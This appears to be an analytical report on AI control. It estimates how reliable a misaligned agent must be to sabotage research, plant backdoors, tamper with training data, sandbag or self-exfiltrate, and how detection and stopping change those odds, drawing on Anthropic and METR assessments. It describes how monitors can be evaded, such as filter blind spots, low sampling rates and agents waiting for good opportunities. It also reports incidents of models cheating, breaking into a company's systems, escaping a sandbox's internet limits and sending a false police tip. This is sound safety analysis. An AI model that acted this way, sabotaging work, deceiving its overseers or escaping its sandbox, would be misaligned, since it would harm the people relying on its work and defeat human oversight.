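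The agent also can't do much worse on the tasks it sabotages than on others, or people may investigate. Suppose it normally succeeds at 80% of tasks but lets its success rate on safety research fall to 40%. Someone who compared just over 20 tasks of each kind would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the agent let its success rate fall only to 70%, they would need about 290 tasks of each kind for the same chance. This fits Anthropic's argument in April that rare and mild sandbagging might go undetected but would do little damage, while sandbagging severe enough to matter would probably be detected.

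This comparison is harder in practice because tasks are rarely equally difficult. Safety research might go badly simply because it is more difficult. In February, Anthropic was not confident that it could detect sandbagging from poor performance in some areas of research, because those areas differ a lot in difficulty and tools.

Its auditing exercises support this caution. In one, an automated auditor examined versions of an older Claude model that researchers had instructed to behave oddly, and it identified the behaviour in seven cases out of ten. One of the three it missed was passive research sandbagging, which is easy to confuse with ordinary weakness. In another, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained those three to hide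 the sabotage.

The best protection against sabotage may be that people already distrust the agent's work. Anthropic noted in April that its staff check important output and results to catch honest mistakes, and that these checks also limit the effect of deliberate ones. It expected this protection to weaken as models became more reliable. People have less reason to check an agent that rarely makes mistakes, so its rare deliberate failures could do more damage than the frequent accidental failures of a worse agent.

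### The double requirement of covert sabotage

To stay deployed, an agent that commits sabotage must also keep its assigned work looking sound. If it succeeds at its assigned work in 60% of attempts and at the sabotage in 30%, and the two are independent, it does both in only 18%. An evaluator who measured the two abilities separately could easily overestimate the danger.

Success at the harm and success at the assigned work may well not be independent. If the agent succeeds at both on the same easy occasions, it could do both up to 30% of the time. If the harm always spoils the assigned work, it would never do both. For example, a planted bug that crashes a program does damage, but it also leads somebody to look for the cause.

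The double requirement matters most for planted flaws and tampered data, because these need time to take effect. It hardly matters for a destructive act, which may have done its damage by the time people notice. Underperforming agents can meet it more easily, because their work only has to look like an honest attempt, and agents fail often enough that one more failure is rarely suspicious.

In Anthropic's tests of acting unnoticed, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time, though the company later told METR that the true figure was probably lower. At an 18% success rate, an agent would complete ten independent covert acts in a row only about once in 28 million tries.

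### What Anthropic and METR concluded

In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of contributing substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. In April, it called the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for earlier models. The table compares how much Anthropic relied, for each model, on the model's apparent lack of harmful goals and on its own checks, and includes METR's view of the February case. These reports have no separate category for simple destruction of data.

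| Pathway | Apparent lack of harmful goals, February → April | Monitoring or data review, February → April | METR on whether the February risk was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady underperformance | Strong → moderate | Weak → weak | Mostly agreed |
| Targeted sabotage of research | Moderate → moderate | Moderate → moderate | Agreed |
| Code backdoors | Moderate → moderate | Moderate → moderate | Agreed |
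| Tampered training data | Strong → moderate | Moderate → weak | Mostly agreed |

Anthropic found that its models could not reliably act covertly on complex tasks. In February, it thought Opus 4.6 would struggle to work out a complicated plan without revealing it in its written reasoning, or to pass such a plan to other instances of itself unnoticed. In April, it found that Mythos Preview had somewhat stronger covert abilities but still could not use them reliably. It also found no sign that the model could pick out the best moments to act. Timing matters most for targeted sabotage, where a single act might do great damage at the right moment but would gain the agent little at the wrong one.

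Anthropic was only moderately confident in all this, because its tests didn't closely resemble the actions it was worried about and a model might have done badly on them on purpose. Steady underperformance also requires much less of the ability that models lack. An agent doesn't have to reason at length about how to do a task badly, so a monitor might find no sign of sabotage in its written reasoning.

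In February, METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk but found parts of the argument weak. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 could hide harmful goals from its tests, but METR was uncertain. METR thought the model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave better in them. It also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. For example, while measuring Opus 4.6's time horizon, METR had found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. These doubts explain why METR only "mostly agreed" about underperformance and tampered data, the risks for which Anthropic's argument relied most on the model having no harmful goals.

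METR also wanted better evidence about what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. It thought the follow-up might have pressured them. METR originally asked Anthropic to say more clearly which abilities sabotage would require, ideally in a testable form. It withdrew that criticism and seven others after the March revision, but its overall conclusion stayed the same.

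Some of METR's confidence in its conclusion came from a fact outside the report, that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The lack of incidents is good evidence against destructive acts, which people tend to notice quickly, but much weaker evidence against planted flaws and steady underperformance, which would also go unnoticed for a few weeks if the sabotage were succeeding.

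### One flaw or one link in a chain

Even successful sabotage of this kind would rarely be a catastrophe in itself, though it could make a later one more likely. In April, Anthropic said that it prioritised actions that could, for example, raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half. If that chance had been 2%, an increase of half would make it 3%. The catastrophe would still most likely not happen, but the extra percentage point would be an enormous harm on average.

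Planting a backdoor leads to catastrophe only if several other things also happen. Suppose an agent has an 18% chance of planting one unnoticed, and the backdoor has a 50% chance of lasting until a more capable model is in use. Suppose this model has a 10% chance of both having harmful goals and finding the backdoor, and then a 30% chance of doing catastrophic damage before anyone stops it. The chance of the whole sequence is about 0.3%. Even if the agent always planted the backdoor unnoticed, the chance would be only 1.5%.

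These invented figures show why the saboteur's own reliability can matter less than what happens afterwards. But multiplying them assumes that the links are independent. A developer that has trained one model with harmful goals may well train its successor in a similar way, which makes the successor more likely to share those goals. The successor would also presumably be more capable, so the agent doing the hardest steps might be the one best able to do them. And an agent that works on a company's code every day could plant more than one flaw.

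The chain can also be much shorter. If a company were about to release a dangerous model based on a single safety test, an agent could complete the chain by rigging that test. This is less likely at Anthropic because it avoids relying heavily on any one experiment. Outside AI research, a destructive act can cause serious harm with no later steps. An agent that deleted a hospital's patient records could endanger lives that day, even if the hospital restored every record by the next morning.

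## How noticing failed attempts changes the required reliability

A hospital that catches an agent trying to delete patient records can take away its access before it tries again. The formula for the chance of at least one success in n tries leaves this out, because it assumes that a failure never stops the agent from trying again. Under that assumption, an agent that succeeds on 5% of its tries will almost certainly succeed if it tries enough times. If people notice some of the failures and stop the agent, its chance can be far lower.

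### The detection formula

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and people notice each failed attempt with probability d, the *detection probability*. Once they notice a failure, the agent gets no more attempts. Each attempt then has three possible results:

- With probability p, the agent succeeds.
- With probability (1 − p)d, it fails and somebody notices, so it never succeeds.
- With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails unnoticed and is back where it started.

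If P is the chance of ever succeeding, an agent that fails unnoticed still has a chance of P. Therefore P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P, which rearranges to

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

For an agent with a 5% success rate per attempt, P is 84% if people notice 1% of failures, 34% if they notice 10%, and about 10% if they notice half. If they notice every failure, the agent gets only one try, so P equals the 5% success rate, and noticing failures can't reduce it further.

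The agent has an even chance of ever succeeding when p = d/(1 + d), which is just under 1% when d is 1%, 9% when d is 10%, and 33% when d is 50%. An even chance of catastrophe is far too high for a safety standard. To keep P below 1%, a developer would need to keep p below about 0.5% when d is 50%, and below about 0.01% when d is 1%.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the agent can try indefinitely, which matters mainly when detection is rare. At a 5% success rate and 1% detection, the agent makes 17 attempts on average before it succeeds or somebody stops it, so a limit of ten attempts would cut its chance of ever succeeding from 84% to 39%. At 50% detection, it makes fewer than two attempts on average, so the same limit would barely affect that chance.

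It also assumes that p and d stay the same and that attempts are independent. If a 5% average means the agent always gets through 5% of defences and never the rest, its chance against a single defence is 5% whatever d is. But footholds can make later attempts easier. A more capable agent may also both succeed more often and fail less conspicuously. If p rose from 5% to 10% while d fell from 50% to 25%, P would rise from about 10% to 31%.

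Detecting one failure may also stop only one copy. Suppose ten copies each keep trying independently until they succeed or are shut down, with a 5% chance of success per attempt and a 50% chance that people notice each failure. If people shut down only the copy whose failure they notice, the chance that at least one copy succeeds is 63%, compared with about 10% if the first detection stopped them all.

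A slow response has a similar effect. If the agent can make ten more tries between the noticed failure and the shutdown, its chance of succeeding at least once rises from about 10% to 46%. In the formula, a failure counts as noticed only if somebody recognises it for what it is and ends the attempts.

### Anthropic's argument from repeated attempts

Anthropic's August 2026 report relies on similar reasoning. Anthropic argues that its staff are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from reversible threats when its models misbehave inside the company. The argument, which leaves out diffuse sandbagging, has four steps:

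1. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts before it caused serious harm.
2. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models.
3. Anthropic would probably notice at least one of them.
4. It would then probably deal with the threat in time.

If the model has to try many times, even fairly poor monitoring can catch it. With a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, Anthropic would have a 95% chance of noticing at least one of sixty attempts. Anthropic is less confident about models that customers use, where it considers prevention only "somewhat likely", although it thinks catastrophic harm is less likely to start with them.

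How many attempts are monitored depends on where the model is working. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic that its fuller monitor samples at only 0.2%. A monitor sampling at that rate would probably have missed all 19 actions that agents took against real targets in the AISI exercise.

A monitor can also flag an attempt that no person ever sees. Anthropic filters its alerts, and researchers then review about 50 cases a week. thezvi reports that the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases. If a monitor samples 25% of attempts and the filter discards half of the genuine cases, the detection probability is at most 12.5%. At that rate, an agent would need an 11% success rate per attempt for an even chance of succeeding before it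 is detected, compared with 20% without the filter.

The filter will inevitably miss some cases, because researchers can't read everything. thezvi worries more that it may always miss the same kinds of case. If it does, repeated attempts of those kinds wouldn't give Anthropic more chances to catch them. Anthropic also thinks a model could in principle predict gaps in the monitoring system, though its models didn't mention the main ones when researchers asked them to guess.

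thezvi's other objection concerns recognition. Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour, such as models going too far to finish a task. An attempt at something much worse might look like more of the same, so staff could notice it without realising that they needed to act.

### Irreversible acts and models that wait

Noticing a failed attempt prevents irreversible harm only if it happens before the first success. Suppose an agent makes up to 30 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, and staff notice 10% of failures and stop the agent when they notice one. If a single success does irreversible harm, the chance of harm is about 34%. Now suppose the damage takes effect only after all 30 attempts, and staff who notice a failure before then will find and undo everything the agent has done. The chance of harm falls to about 4%, because the agent must succeed at least once without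 anyone noticing any of its failures.

Anthropic's separate argument for irreversible threats relies much less on the number of attempts, since a theft of weights might involve only one attempt. In thezvi's reading, the claim that staff would detect such a threat refers to Anthropic's analysis of the eight pathways, which thezvi did not find convincing.

The argument for reversible threats is also weaker if the model waits for a good opportunity. An agent might have a 60% chance of success at one opportunity in twenty and about a 2% chance at the rest, which averages about 5%. If it tries at every opportunity and people notice half its failures, it has about a 10% chance of ever succeeding. If it recognises the good opportunities and ignores the others, its chance is 75%, and its first attempt is more likely to succeed than to fail and be noticed.

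thezvi expects that capable models might behave this way. A person who would lose everything by being caught often waits until the odds are very good or the chance is about to disappear. Models that understood the risks might likewise make no attempts until well after they had become able to succeed, and then start suddenly. A clean record would be weak evidence against such a model.

Anthropic's main reply is that its models are bad at *selective action*, which means misbehaving only on well-chosen occasions. However, a model that was good at this might behave well in tests. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that models may change suddenly as they grow.

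### METR's October 2026 review

METR also judged that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR thought Anthropic's report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

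METR was relying on a low p more than a high d. A low p is a less durable safeguard, because p tends to rise with each new model. If d is 50%, an increase in p from 0.1% to 1% raises the chance of ever succeeding from 0.2% to 2%. If d is only 1%, the same increase raises that chance from 9% to 50%.

The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it made no redactions. METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

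### How long detection has taken

Anthropic's argument depends on people noticing an attempt in time to respond, and several recent cases suggest that noticing can take months. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police considered the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. That delay includes the time taken to tell the police, so Anthropic may have known about the tip sooner.

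The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. But an agent with a 5% success rate that attempted something irreversible once a day would have had a 95% chance of succeeding within two months. After finding this and similar cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That response nearly fits the formula's assumption that one detection ends all attempts, but it came too late to fit the assumption that they end immediately.

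An earlier break-in took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real company's systems in January 2026. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident because it left out the relevant transcripts. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

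A search on that scale is good evidence that few similar incidents remain hidden. It would also help against a planted flaw, which staff could still remove after seven months, but it would do little against a theft of weights.

In April 2026, contractors at outside companies obtained a key that gave them access to several of Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, they could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The case involved people rather than AI agents, but it suggests that most of the delay can come before anyone notices a problem.

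### How quickly OpenAI can stop an agent

OpenAI has recently focused on stopping agents faster once the decision to stop them has been made. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced in November 2026 for its research computers. Each research job gets an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. Within 35 seconds of an order to stop, the job can no longer get output from the model. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose access to the models.

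The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, not when the agent misbehaves. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a person or a monitoring system must first decide to intervene. The job's own program may also keep running without the model, so a file transfer the agent already started might continue. OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used the system or how many alerts were false.

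An incident in September shows why the decision to stop a run matters. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a research model got past the internet restrictions in its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically and staff were unsure whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had already adopted a stricter rule in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the rule requires staff to halt a process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

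The table compares these delays for an agent that needs an hour per try. The last column shows the success rate per try that the agent would need for a 50% chance of succeeding before the delay ends.

| Case | Delay measured from | Delay | Further tries | Success rate for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | Order to stop | Up to 35 seconds | 0 | – |
| OpenAI's August rule | Alert | 30 minutes | 0 | – |
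| Anthropic's leaked key | Anthropic learning of it | 90 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| OpenAI's September run | Detection | About 2.5 hours | 2 | 29% |
| Claude's false police tip | The act | About 2 months | About 1,440 | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.6's break-in | The act | About 7 months | About 5,000 | 0.01% |

None of these agents is known to have kept trying for the whole period, so the last two columns are hypothetical. Still, cutting the response time from hours to seconds would make little difference to a company that took months to notice the first failure. OpenAI has also tried to notice more failures, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it now monitors its leading models in most settings, including every internal deployment in which they use tools.

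### Blocking an attempt before it succeeds

Noticing failures gives little protection against an agent that rarely fails. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, people notice half its failures, and it keeps trying until it succeeds or is noticed, it has about a 95% chance of eventually succeeding. A monitor that checks actions before they take effect can also stop attempts that would have succeeded.

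Anthropic added this kind of monitoring to its evaluations after the summer's incidents. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, the monitoring checks for attempts to leave the test environment or reach the internet unexpectedly. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Suppose such a monitor blocks a share b of all attempts, whether or not they would have succeeded, and the agent gets no more attempts after the first block. If nobody notices the failures that get past the monitor, the agent's chance of ever succeeding is (1 − b)p / ((1 − b)p + b). For the agent with a 90% success rate, a monitor that blocks half of its attempts reduces that chance from 95% to 47%. An agent that never made a mistake would still have only a 50% chance. However, the monitor has to detect an attempt before its consequences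 appear, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

### Required success rates for each behaviour

The final table applies the same reasoning to each behaviour, with detection probabilities of 1% and 50%. It assumes unlimited, independent attempts and constant rates. Except where noted, it also assumes that people notice only failures and that noticing one immediately ends all attempts.

Replication needs a different calculation, because noticing one copy's failure may remove only that copy. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, each failure is noticed with probability d, and each copy keeps trying until one of its failures is noticed, a copy makes p/((1 − p)d) new copies on average. This is its reproduction number, R. When R is above 1, a line of copies starting from a single copy dies out with probability 1/R, so an even chance of survival requires an R of 2 and a success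 rate of 2d/(1 + 2d).

For behaviours that need many successes, detection can reverse the earlier conclusion that an unreliable agent is dangerous enough. An agent might have to get 250 bad documents into a training set before anyone notices a failure. If P is its chance of getting each document in before a failure is noticed, its chance of getting all 250 in is P²⁵⁰, as in a chain of 250 steps. Even if only 1% of failures are noticed, the agent needs to get 78% of its documents through, whereas 10% could be enough if rejected documents had no consequences.

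Steady underperformance works the same way if a "failure" is a piece of poor work that looks suspicious, and d is the chance that somebody then concludes it was deliberate. Deliberate poor work is so hard to tell from ordinary mistakes that the true d may be well below 1%. If d were 0.01%, the 59% in the table would fall to 1.4%.

| Behaviour | Assumptions | Success rate for even odds, 1% detection | Success rate for even odds, 50% detection |
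|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration | One success is enough | 1% | 33% |
| Self-exfiltration, slow response | The agent gets ten more tries after the first noticed failure | 0.8% | 6% |
| Self-exfiltration, with blocking | A monitor blocks 1% or 50% of all tries, and the first block ends them; nobody notices other failures | 1% | 100% |
| Autonomous replication | A noticed failure removes one copy; suitable machines never run out; the line must survive indefinitely | 2% | 50% |
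| Destructive act | One success is enough, and there is no usable backup | 1% | 33% |
| Planted flaw | The agent stops after one success; the flaw must last a year, with a 1% (low) or 5% (high) monthly chance of discovery | 1.3% | 86% |
| Tampered training data | 250 documents must get through | 78% | 99.4% |
| Steady underperformance | 100 pieces of poor work must pass as honest | 59% | 98.6% |
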